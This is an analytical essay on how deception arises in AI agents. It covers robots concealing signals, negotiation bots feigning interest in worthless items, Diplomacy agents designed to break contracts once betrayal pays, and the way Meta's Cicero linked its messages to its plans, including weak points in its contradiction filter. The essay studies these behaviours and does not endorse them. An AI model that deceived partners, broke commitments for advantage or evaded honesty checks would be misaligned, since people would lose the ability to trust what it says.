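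By the behavioural definition of deception, the 2007 experiment provides stronger evidence than the 2009 one. In 2007, robots lit up away from the food and colonies scored lower than those without lights, which suggests that robots followed false signals. The 2009 experiment mainly shows concealment. Robots that turned off their lights at the food withheld information from the others, and the light that remained was still slightly useful. Counting flashes would not settle whether robots were deceiving each other, because the same three researchers found in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011) that how often robots signalled was a poor guide to whether their signals were reliable.

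The origin of the behaviour is much clearer. The robots had no human examples or instructions, nothing in the score rewarded misleading signals, and the rules did not require them, so the behaviour was emergent in the strict sense. It also needed only a very simple mechanism. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, takes these experiments as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity.

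### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the negotiation agents that feigned interest in worthless items. Unlike the robots, these agents used English, which they learned from people.

Two players have to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) between them. Each player sees what the items are worth to them but not what they are worth to the other player. The full set is worth 10 points to each player. The players exchange messages until one of them marks the deal as done, and then both enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score 0. They also score 0 if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

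Consider a pool of one book, two hats and three balls, with these values:

| | Book | Each hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Both players want the book. If B gets the book and the balls and A gets the hats, A scores 6 and B scores 10. But A can start by claiming to want the balls, which are worthless to A, and later offer to give them up in return for the book and the hats. If B believes the claim, A seems to be making a real concession, and B may give up the book in return. A then scores 10 and B scores 3.

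Lewis and colleagues measured the efficiency of the agents' deals by checking whether either player could have done better without the other doing worse. Both of these deals pass that test, so it does not detect the deception.

### How the agents learned to bargain

Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 negotiations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They trained a neural network to predict each word of these conversations, given one player's values. The resulting agent wrote fluent messages but was too willing to compromise.

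The researchers then improved the imitation agent with reinforcement learning. The agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation agent, and its reward was its own final score. After each conversation, the training procedure subtracted the agent's average score so far from its new score. A positive result made the words the agent had used more likely, and a negative result made them less likely. Later words counted more, with the weight falling by 5% for each step back from the end of the conversation.

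In the example, suppose A has averaged 6 points so far. An honest conversation that earns 6 changes nothing. Because A chooses its words partly at random, it will sometimes ask for the balls. If that conversation earns 10 points, the procedure strengthens all of A's words in it, including the request for the balls. A word 20 steps before the end gets about 36% of the weight of the last word. The procedure never compares what A wrote with what A values.

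Lewis and colleagues also tried a method called rollouts, in which the agent plans during the conversation. Before each turn, the agent generates ten possible messages. For each message, it simulates five ways the rest of the conversation might go, using the same network to write both players' words. It then sends the message with the highest average score. They point out that this can favour deception, because a deceptive message may lead to a high score even if the agent would be unlikely to send it by imitation alone.

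They tested four agents on new sets of items. In the scores below, the agent's average comes first and its partner's second, with failed negotiations counted as 0.

| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 / 5.1 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% |
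| Both | 8.3 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

Both methods worked well against the imitation agent, but the gains mostly disappeared against people. The agent that used both methods scored more than its human partners, but slightly less than the imitation agent had against people. Reinforcement learning alone scored higher than imitation only if we leave out failed negotiations (6.4 points versus 6.2). People often preferred to walk away with nothing when an agent kept repeating the same demand.

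### How good is the evidence of feigned interest?

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their agents showed interest in a worthless item and later conceded it. They don't say how many cases they found, which agents produced them or how often the tactic worked.

The paper includes one example conversation, from the agent that used both methods. The agent and a human had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats were worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. It first offered the human the ball and asked for everything else. The human refused because the ball was not worth enough. The agent then wrote that it needed the hats and that the human could have the rest. The human agreed, and the agent scored 10 points to the human's 6.

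This fits the description of feigned interest, but a simpler explanation is that the agent always asks for almost everything and then retreats. That would produce the same conversation even if the request for the books had no effect on the human. The agent also never said it valued the books, so it did not strictly lie. To show that the request mattered, someone could replay the negotiation with and without it and compare the scores.

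The agents may also have learned the behaviour from the human conversations. Lewis and colleagues write that the people in their data were "generally honest", but they give no figures for this either. The workers had a reason to mislead each other, since the instructions were to try hard to get points and a maximal score earned a $0.05 bonus on top of the usual $0.15. Some of the thousands of conversations very likely contained feigned interest.

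The agents also reused much of what people had written. When the imitation agent negotiated with itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data. Lewis and colleagues trained this agent further with reinforcement learning, repeatedly returning to the human data so that it would keep writing English. The final agent may therefore have taken its requests from people and learned from its score when to ask for worthless items.

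Because the researchers assigned everyone's values, one could answer this question by counting how often each agent and the human workers asked for an item worthless to them and later traded it away. If the trained agents did this much more often than people in similar positions, the score would be the likely cause. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), a later study that used the same negotiations, compared agents on how human their language was, their scores, how often they reached a deal and how varied their messages were, but none of these measures would show feigned interest.

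Lewis and colleagues say that the agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design." This is true of the reward, and the researchers gave no instruction to deceive, but the agents may have learned deception from the human examples. The agents are therefore weaker evidence of emergent deception than the robots, although the agents' messages are much closer to what people usually mean by deceiving someone.

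Another habit shows more directly how the score could shape the agents' messages. The agent with both methods often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, such words usually came at the end, and the other player rarely kept bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to predict the same response to its own messages, which made an offer that opened with agreement appear more likely to succeed. The people who negotiated with the agent kept bargaining and found the habit frustrating.

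### Trial and error, or a model of the listener

Lewis and colleagues also write that deceit requires "hypothesising the other agent's beliefs", and that children learn it relatively late. The robots are a counterexample, at least if deception is defined by behaviour, because they had no way of representing what another robot believed. Robots that lit up in the wrong places scored better and left more descendants.

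*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this "model-free" deception, which an agent learns by trial and error, from "model-based" deception, in which the agent predicts what another agent will infer from an action and chooses the action for that reason. The negotiation agents fall between the two. They learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning, and they use rollouts to predict what the partner will write, without separately estimating what the partner believes.

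Alon and colleagues built a small game to study model-based deception. A buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's tastes watches, then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's score is its enjoyment of both fruits it gets, minus the distance it walked and the price it paid. The seller's score is the price of the fruit it sells. The buyer's enjoyment values for an apple and an orange add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

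Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange is 8, and the buyer enjoys an apple at 1 and an orange at 9. To keep the sums short, assume that buyers always take the option they think is better. (In the original model they sometimes make mistakes.)

1. A naive buyer thinks only about the first fruit. The orange gives 9 − 8 = 1 and the apple gives 1 − 2 = −1, so it takes the orange. The seller concludes that an orange must be worth at least 8 to this buyer, and charges 8. The buyer gains 1 again, for a total of 2.
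2. A buyer that models the seller takes the apple and loses 1. A seller that expects naive buyers concludes that an orange is worth less than 8 to this one. If all the values below 8 are equally likely, the seller earns most on average by charging 4.5 for it. The buyer gains 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, for a total of 3.5.

The deceptive buyer gives up 2 points on the first fruit compared with the naive buyer, and recovers them through the lower price. Its behaviour also meets the intention-based definition of deception introduced earlier, because if the low price were guaranteed, the buyer would have no reason to take the apple and would walk to the orange. Nobody has reported a test of this kind for Lewis and colleagues' agents in *Deal or No Deal?*, so it is unclear whether the agents' requests for worthless items depend on the partner's reaction.

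The buyer's score does not reward it for hiding its tastes. Alon and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which researchers rewarded competing agents for revealing little about their intentions. Alon and colleagues gave the buyer a model of the seller's reasoning and computed its best policy from that model, so the buyer did not learn to deceive through play. They conclude that the deception comes from combining such a model with a conflict of interest, not from the model alone.

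When a listener changes, a deceiver that learned by trial and error will probably keep using a trick until the trick has failed repeatedly, while one that plans can stop as soon as it updates its model of the listener.

### How scepticism limits the gain

A seller that knows about deceptive buyers can defend itself. In Alon and colleagues' game, when an apple is very close, these buyers take it whatever their tastes. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls this kind of equilibrium, in which every type of sender sends the same signal, "pooling". Because the choice reveals nothing about the buyer's tastes, the sceptical seller ignores it and charges 5 for each fruit. If the seller in the example responds the same way, the deceptive buyer gains 9 − 5 = 4 from the orange and ends with a total of 3, down from 3.5.

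That is still more than the naive buyer's 2. Because the seller is sceptical, it no longer has a false belief, but it also lacks the information an honest choice would have given it, and the buyer profits from that. The buyer is now concealing information rather than deceiving the seller, much as the robots' lights became less informative without reliably pointing the wrong way.

Alon and colleagues then added a buyer that models the sceptical seller. They describe this buyer as "essentially cornered", able to deceive only in small ways, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away. The extra level of reasoning therefore helped much less than the first, although they limit this conclusion to games like theirs.

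A similar limit applies to feigned interest in negotiation. Suppose half of all players really want the balls and always ask for them, and a quarter of the others ask too. A player who asks then really wants the balls 80% of the time, so B has reason to treat giving them up as a concession. If all the others ask too, the figure drops to 50%, which is what B believed before hearing anything. As the lie becomes more common, each lie can gain less, and honest players also lose the benefit of being believed.

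Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed during training because the agents' language drifted away from English when both of them learned. The same feigned interest could therefore keep working on the partner across thousands of simulated conversations. People were harder to exploit, but they were also reacting to stubborn demands, so their refusals do not show that they saw through the tactic. It is still an open question whether the tactic would work against a partner that learns.

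Robots did slowly become less responsive to each other's signals. In the 2009 experiment, those that evolved among others able to hide food ended up about 30% as attracted to blue light as those that evolved among random lights. Floreano and colleagues found that attraction to blue light was still falling in the last 200 generations of their experiment with unrelated robots. Misleading signals can therefore benefit senders for a long time before receivers adapt.

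Scepticism also has drawbacks. Alon and colleagues note that an agent can end up worse off if it wrongly suspects a naive partner, and that the computation grows very quickly with each further level of reasoning about the other's reasoning. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates groups that share a common pool. Deceivers pretend to contribute but don't, and interrogators give up some of their own payoff to question them and punish the ones they catch. Agents tend to copy the strategies that earn more. The study found that cooperation could recover if the group investigated and punished both open free-riding and deception, case by case and without a central authority. The researchers wrote the deceivers' strategy themselves, so the simulations show how deception spreads or declines once it exists, but not how an agent discovers it.

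In Alon and colleagues' game, the buyer and seller meet only once, and Lewis and colleagues' agent starts each negotiation with no memory of the previous one. An agent that sends a false message in these games can therefore lose the current deal, but not a partner's trust in later ones.

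## Why agreements in Diplomacy are worth breaking

In Diplomacy, the same seven players negotiate before every turn, so a player who breaks a promise usually has to deal with the victim again. Players break promises anyway, including some they had meant to keep.

Austria and Italy face this choice from the start. Each begins with three supply centres, and Austria's Trieste lies next to Italy's Venice. Each country can keep a unit there to guard against the other, but both can expand faster if they use those units elsewhere. Calhamer, who designed the game, writes in *Introduction to Diplomacy* (1975) that players of these countries sometimes trust each other enough to do this on the first turn. He also warns that if one side withdraws while the other attacks, the side that withdrew loses the centre and probably the game.

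Suppose Austria agrees in good faith not to attack Venice when Italy's army leaves. Before the agreement, an attack would have failed because the Italian army there was equally strong. Now Austria expects Venice to be empty, so the agreement has made an attack more attractive. All players reveal their orders at once, so Italy cannot wait to see whether Austria has kept its word before leaving Venice.

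A player can benefit from a false promise without capturing anything. In an example from Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules* (2008), Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave, then orders it to stay. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. The German army cannot enter Prussia, so the fleet cannot enter Berlin, and Germany has wasted both orders.

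### When keeping a promise stops paying

The main reason to keep a promise is how the other player will respond in later turns. Suppose two allies each score 3 per turn while both keep an agreement. If one breaks it, that player scores 5 that turn and the other scores 0. After that, neither trusts the other, and both score 1 per turn.

Breaking the agreement therefore gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later turn. Players usually give later turns less weight, if only because the game might end first. If each turn counts w times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 2(w + w² + w³ + …), which equals 2w/(1 − w). These losses are at least as large as the 2-point gain only if w is at least 1/2, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if the next turn counts at least half as much as the current one.

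More generally, if a player who breaks the agreement scores D now and P in each later turn, w must be at least (D − 3)/(D − P).

| Situation | Score now for breaking the agreement | Score per turn afterwards | Smallest w at which keeping it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The ally has left a border undefended | 7 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The ally can retaliate only weakly | 5 | 2 | 2/3 |
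| The ally cannot retaliate | 5 | 3 | none |
| The ally retaliates harder | 5 | 0 | 2/5 |

Suppose w is 0.6 for Austria. In the first row, Austria does best by keeping the agreement. Once Italy relies on the agreement and leaves Venice empty, the second row applies, and Austria does better by attacking. Austria could have promised sincerely if it had not thought ahead to what Italy's withdrawal would make possible.

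Calhamer's advice about attacking an ally, which players call stabbing, is consistent with the third and fourth rows: "Stab only when you can overwhelm the opponent, thus preventing retaliation." A successful attack also makes the next one easier, because a player who loses a centre must remove a unit and the player who takes it can build one. An attacker with five units against four may soon have six against three.

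Some agreements give neither side much to gain by breaking them. Germany and Russia might agree to stay out of Prussia, Silesia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea, none of which is a supply centre. A player who moves into one of them captures nothing that turn, and the other player can then respond. Calhamer writes that such alliances tend to last a long time.

All of this assumes a later turn. Suppose both allies know which turn is the last. On that turn, breaking the agreement scores 5 instead of 3 if the other player keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player also breaks it, so both break it. On the turn before, each knows that the other will break the agreement next time whatever happens now. Keeping it therefore gains nothing later, and both break it then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

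Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, which makes this reasoning less exact. The game ends when someone controls 18 centres or when the surviving players agree to a draw. But players can often see the end coming. Calhamer describes pairs of large powers that plan to share a draw with 17 centres each. Either one can then win at once by taking one centre from the other, and the victim will have no turn left to retaliate.

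### Programs that negotiate

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, measured how much programs gain by breaking agreements in Diplomacy and how well retaliation deters them from doing so. Their study, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, appeared in Nature Communications in 2022.

They started with agents that Anthony, Eccles and colleagues had trained to play Diplomacy without communication in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). The agents first learned to imitate the moves in a dataset of human games, then improved through reinforcement learning. In each position, the training procedure sampled some plausible sets of orders for a player, simulated what the others might do, and selected the set that gave the player the best estimated chance of winning. It then trained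 the agents on the resulting games and repeated the process.

This training produced two neural networks. One suggests plausible orders, and the other estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Kramár and colleagues kept both networks fixed and added separate procedures for negotiating.

In experiments with ordinary Diplomacy, a typical round produces dozens of private messages per player, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025). The agents that Kramár and colleagues built don't use natural language. They can only offer and accept contracts between two players about the coming turn, under one of two protocols:

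- In Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract is peace. Neither side may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it. An agent can be at peace with several others at once.
- In Propose-Choose, a contract specifies what every unit on both sides will do. Each agent may propose one contract to each other player, then chooses one from all those it has offered or received. A contract takes effect only if both sides choose it, so each agent has at most one per turn.

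To decide whether to propose peace to Germany, an agent playing France samples orders for all seven players as if there were no contracts. It averages its estimated chance of winning over the resulting positions. It then replaces only the French and German orders that would violate the peace, and averages again. If the second average is higher, it proposes peace.

Propose-Choose requires more judgement, because the other side is unlikely to choose a contract that mostly benefits the proposer. The agent combines promising orders for itself with promising orders for its partner, then looks for the combination with the highest product of the two players' gains over having no deal. This rule is known as the Nash bargaining solution.

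For example, suppose that without a deal A has a 10% chance of winning and B has a 20% chance. One contract would raise these to 18% and 21%, and another to 14% and 24%. The first contract's gains are 8 points and 1 point, which multiply to 8. The second's are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so the agent prefers the second. The agent also simulates what each player could get from a deal with someone else, because a player with a good alternative has less to gain from this one.

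At first, contracts were binding, so agents called Baseline Negotiators could give only orders that their contracts allowed. In games against the original silent agents, they won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, since each had more possible partners.

Other researchers have also made deals binding. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a negotiation agent for a Diplomacy contest whose software did not let agents break their deals.

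### Agents that break their contracts

Kramár and colleagues next made contracts non-binding and introduced two agents that could break them. Both negotiate exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does, so their partners cannot recognise them by their offers.

The Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had never agreed to anything, without considering that its partner will keep the contract. It can still benefit, because it remains free to attack a partner that has agreed to peace and will not attack it.

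The Conditional Deviator uses what it knows about the partner. It chooses its orders in four steps:

1. It assumes that every partner will keep its side of the contract, and simulates the coming turn on that basis.
2. It finds the best orders it can, ignoring its own obligations.
3. It finds the best orders that respect all its contracts.
4. It gives the first set of orders if their estimated value is higher, and the second set otherwise.

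A standoff that Calhamer describes shows how valuable it can be to know where another player will move. Italy owns Tunis and Naples, and Italy and Turkey each have one fleet that can reach either centre. If both fleets try to enter the same centre, neither moves and Italy keeps both. Otherwise, Turkey takes one. When both sides choose at random, Turkey succeeds half the time. But if Italy has agreed to send its fleet to Tunis in return for a Turkish withdrawal, Turkey is sure to take Naples by moving there, as long as Italy keeps its word.

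Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators in games with both. Simple Deviators had a smaller but significant advantage. Non-binding agreements therefore still helped, but they mostly helped the agents that broke them.

These agents break commitments, but it is less clear that they lie. A Conditional Deviator accepts a contract before choosing its orders, so at that point it has no plan that contradicts what it agreed to. Its negotiating procedure evaluates the contract as if both sides will keep it, and another procedure checks only afterwards whether breaking it would be better. A person who reasoned this way might honestly say they had meant to keep the promise. But anyone who read the agent's code could predict that it would keep the contract only when breaking it offered no advantage.

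### Shunning and punishing

Kramár and colleagues tested two types of defending agent. Both keep their contracts and behave like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them. They then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

Binary Negotiators refuse all further contracts with the deviator. The deviator loses the benefit of future cooperation but suffers no other penalty, and *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes this as a mild reaction. Against Conditional Deviators, Binary Negotiators either won more often or at least significantly reduced the deviators' advantage. Deviators could still have an advantage when few of the other players were Binary Negotiators.

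Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the deviator lose. A normal agent chooses the orders that give it the highest estimated chance of winning, while a Sanctioning Agent maximises the difference between its own estimated chance and the deviator's. Suppose one set of orders would give the agent a 20% chance and the deviator 15%, while another would give them 18% and 8%. A normal agent would choose the first set, but a Sanctioning Agent would accept the lower chance of winning because the second set increases its lead over the deviator from 5 points to 10.

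When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. This matches the last row of the earlier table, where harsher retaliation makes promises worth keeping even for a player who cares less about the future. Conditional Deviators broke a contract whenever they expected even a slight gain, so they often turned other players against them early in the game.

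### An agent that waits

A more patient agent might do better. Kramár and colleagues therefore built the Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until two conditions hold at once:

- The immediate gain from breaking its contracts, measured as an increase in its estimated chance of winning, is above a threshold.
- The other players' ability to retaliate is below a second threshold. The agent mainly measures this by how likely its strongest contract partner would be to win after the betrayal. If that partner is far ahead of all the other players, the agent uses their combined chance instead, because a dominant partner would probably turn against it anyway.

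Once both conditions hold, it behaves as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents, and played over 40,000 games with each pair. These were the results for the most successful thresholds:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more often | 1.0% more often |
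| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of a betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that the Learned Deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The threat of sanctions removed nearly all of the advantage and the broken contracts. The few remaining betrayals came late, but still 17 to 19 turns before the end on average, so the agent was not simply waiting until nobody could respond.

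Comparing the last row with an average player's win rate, which is about 14% in a seven-player game, is likely to exaggerate the benefit of betrayal. The Learned Deviator betrays a partner only when it has a lot to gain and the others are weak, so it would probably have won many of those games anyway. The overall win rate is a fairer measure, and the benefit there is tiny and may be partly luck. If every game has one winner, the standard error of such a comparison over 40,000 games is about 1.4%, and the researchers selected the best result from many pairs of thresholds.

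The number of broken contracts also gives an incomplete picture of the Learned Deviator's honesty. It keeps more than 99% of its contracts but breaks those where a partner's trust is most valuable to it. Under the behavioural definition of deception, this pattern matters more than the total. A player who broke one contract in 500 through carelessness would have the same total, but the breaches would not be timed to its advantage.

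Punishing a deviator also lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, and the loss grows as more players deviate. Sanctioning Agents in a fixed population punish anyway, but an agent that could learn might stop, or start to break contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues concluded from these incentives that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents might help, since a betrayal at the end of one game could then hurt the betrayer in the next.

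### What the researchers built in

Kramár and colleagues programmed the Simple Deviator to ignore its contracts and the Conditional Deviator to break them whenever it expected to gain. Neither agent discovered this behaviour or changed it through experience. Programming an agent to deceive in this way is at least as direct as instructing it to.

The Learned Deviator learned when to betray, but the researchers built in its ability to do so. They chose which two quantities it would consider and what it would do once they passed their thresholds. Learning set only the thresholds, by trying combinations and keeping the one that won most often. A high enough threshold for the gain would have produced an agent that never broke a contract, but the search settled on thresholds that led to rare betrayals, which only the reward for winning favoured.

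Kramár and colleagues find it striking that the Learned Deviator resembles human players, who sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game rewards this strategy, which fits the repeated-game calculation. But they gave the agent a rule to wait until the gain is large and its opponents are weak, which is more likely late in the game. A stronger test of their suggestion would use an agent that had to work out for itself what to wait for.

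Human examples probably contributed little to the broken promises. The original agents learned only the moves from human games, some of which may have included attacks on trusting allies. An attack that breaks a promise looks the same on the board as any other attack, and the reinforcement learning that followed took place in a game where players could not make promises.

The study is therefore strong evidence that breaking agreements helps an agent when nobody retaliates, but weak evidence that agents will learn to do so unprompted. The Simple Deviator is the most informative case. The researchers let it make agreements without changing how it chose its moves, and they did not have to teach it to attack its partners or give it a reason to mislead them. A program that plans its moves separately from its promises will break some of them by default. Cicero's designers tried to prevent this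 by basing its messages on the moves it had planned.

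## How Cicero was built to be honest and where falsehood could enter

Cicero's two main parts are a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The messages can be honest only if they match the moves the planner has chosen. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, Science, 2022) explains how Meta's team connected the two parts, and its supplement (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the details. The team included Noam Brown, who had worked on Libratus and Pluribus, and Mike Lewis, who had worked on the 2017 negotiation agents.

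The team trained Cicero on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, a website where people play Diplomacy. About 40,000 of these games included messages, almost 13 million in all. Cicero then played anonymously in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, where it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues say Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" in the league.

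### From the conversation to a move

Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and has just received a message from Italy. Cicero first predicts what every player will do. An imitation model trained on human games uses the board and Cicero's conversations to assign a probability to each plausible set of orders. Cicero considers 35 sets for each player.

False messages easily mislead the imitation model. In one position that Brown and colleagues describe, it gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now put the probability of a convoy to Belgium at 85%. People usually send such thanks after a real agreement, and the model had learned to treat them as evidence of one.

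The planner corrects these predictions with an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player i tries to maximise

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

- π_i is the player's policy, and π_−i stands for the policies of everyone else.
- u_i is the score the player can expect if everyone follows these policies.
- τ_i is the "anchor policy", the imitation model's prediction for this player.
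- D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far π_i departs from τ_i. It is zero when the two are the same, and grows as π_i favours orders that τ_i considers unlikely.
- λ sets the cost of departing from the anchor policy.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders a probability proportional to τ_i × exp(u_i/λ), where τ_i is the orders' anchor probability and u_i is their expected score. Suppose the imitation model assigns a probability of 90% to Italy keeping an agreement and 10% to Italy attacking, and an attack would raise Italy's expected score by 0.02. If λ is 0.3, piKL gives an attack a probability of 11%, close to the imitation model's 10%. If λ is 0.01, the probability is 45%, and if λ is 0.001, an attack is almost certain.

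Because how opportunistic Italy is is unknown, Cicero draws λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 and averages over many rounds. It predicts Italy's move by combining what people tend to do after such a conversation with what Italy would gain by doing something else, without explicitly classifying Italy's message as a lie or not. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used Cicero's estimates of expected scores to build a separate detector for deceptive proposals.

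Because conversations are private, Cicero runs piKL separately with each of the other six players. It then combines the predictions and chooses its own move, mainly by expected score but with a small preference for moves that fit its conversations.

The expected scores come from a value function, a neural network trained on games that Cicero played against copies of itself. The copies exchanged no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. The value function's inputs therefore include the board and recent orders, but not the players' messages.

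### From a move to a message

The planner passes its results to the language model as an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. An intent has three parts:

1. Cicero's own move this turn. This is the single move that the planner currently prefers.
2. The partner's move this turn. Cicero looks for moves that the partner might well make and that a person might plausibly discuss in this conversation. From these, it selects the one that is best for Cicero.
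3. Both players' moves up to the next movement turn. A model that imitates human intents supplies these.

The language model then writes candidate messages that fit the board, the conversation and the intent. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the partner's support, the message might ask for that support. Several filters check the candidates. One uses a group of 16 classifiers to detect nonsense, and it rejected 53% of messages in tournament games.

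Cicero recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message. When the negotiation period ends, it plays the move from its most recent intent.

### How the team tied words to plans

To train the language model to follow intents, the engineers needed an intent for every human message, but the game records did not include players' plans. If the engineers used the moves that players later made as the intents, a player who offered to support an ally and then attacked would teach the language model to offer support when the plan was to attack.

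Cicero's engineers trained a separate intent model to infer which moves a message implied, using only turns they judged truthful. To select these, they had another language model estimate how likely someone was to complain at the start of the next turn, with messages such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. On 194 messages the researchers had labelled by hand, 97% of the inferred intents contained the right orders, compared with 93% before the filtering.

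The labels make even lies useful for training. A false offer of support is labeled "support", so the language model learns to offer support when support is planned. The engineers did not remove the lies from the language model's own training data.

The second honesty measure was to give the language model the move that Cicero planned for the current turn. The engineers could have made it lie by supplying a different move. Bakhtin and colleagues write that their choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", but risks revealing to an opponent where Cicero will attack.

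The team had practical reasons for choosing honesty. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes team member Adam Lerer, who says the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". His comment doesn't make clear how far they had tried to make Cicero deceive. Andrew Goff, a champion Diplomacy player who worked on the project, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie.

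The published simulations do not show this advantage. Against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0% on average, while a version with no intents or filters scored 35.5%. Brown and colleagues warn that these opponents responded mainly to the number of messages they received, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to honesty.

The third measure was a filter for messages that contradict the intent. It compares the probability of Cicero's planned move before and after adding the candidate message to the conversation. If the message makes the move noticeably less likely, the filter rejects it. For example, if Cicero plans to attack Belgium, the filter should reject a promise to stay out of Belgium, because the promise makes the attack seem less likely.

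The team calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from games with an early version of Cicero, and 20 of those messages contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%) and also rejected 24% of the other messages. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. The 65% estimate may also be too high, because the team chose the filter's threshold using the same messages. If the final version produced contradictions at the same rate and sent about 130 messages a game, roughly one contradictory message per game would get through.

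The filter may also miss denials of the attacks that the earlier conversation has made hardest to expect. Its threshold is −0.005, which appears to be a simple difference in probability. If so, the filter cannot catch a denial of an attack whose probability was already below 0.005, because that probability cannot fall by 0.005.

Two expert players rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's planned move, compared with 83% for a version that knew the game state but had no intents. Both experts were on the Cicero team and chose the situations, but they did not know which version had written each message.

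### Why a truthful promise can be broken

These measures compare a message with Cicero's plan at the time, but Cicero can change the plan after sending the message. In a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Lewis says that Cicero was designed "to never intentionally backstab", though "sometimes it changes its mind". Posting on Reddit from the team's account, MetaAI_Official, Goff said that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident.

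A partner's trust can cause the change, as in the earlier example of Austria and Italy. Suppose Cicero, as Austria, would raise its expected score by 0.05 if it took an empty Venice, and lower it by 0.01 if it attacked a defended one. At first it estimates a 10% chance that Venice will be empty. An attack would lower its score by 0.004 on average, so it plans peace and truthfully says so. Italy then agrees to withdraw, and Cicero's estimate rises to 90%. An attack would now raise its score by 0.044 on average.

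Whether Cicero keeps its promise depends on how it makes its final choice. It selects the move with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability of the move given the dialogue)

The probability comes from the imitation model, and the second term is Cicero's only direct reason to do what its conversations suggest. If the promised move has probability 0.9 and the betrayal 0.01, the second term gives the promised move an advantage of 0.003 × ln(0.9/0.01), or about 0.0135. Cicero therefore breaks the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.0135. The gain of 0.044 in Venice is more than three times as large.

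These probabilities are invented, but the value function does estimate a player's share of the final score on a scale from 0 to 1. An average player gets 1/7, or about 0.143, so a gain of 0.0135 is about 9% of an average share.

Capturing one supply centre can be worth much more than that. In the league, each player's share was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. Suppose a game is about to end with Cicero and its ally on six centres each and the other players on 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3. Cicero's share is 36/172, or 0.209. If it takes one centre from its ally, its share becomes 49/174, or 0.282. The gain of 0.072 is over five times the threshold, so a one-in-five chance of the capture would justify breaking the promise if a failed attempt didn't lower Cicero's share.

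A firmer promise raises the threshold only slowly:

| Probability of the promised move | Probability of the betrayal | Gain needed to break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0135 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0276 |

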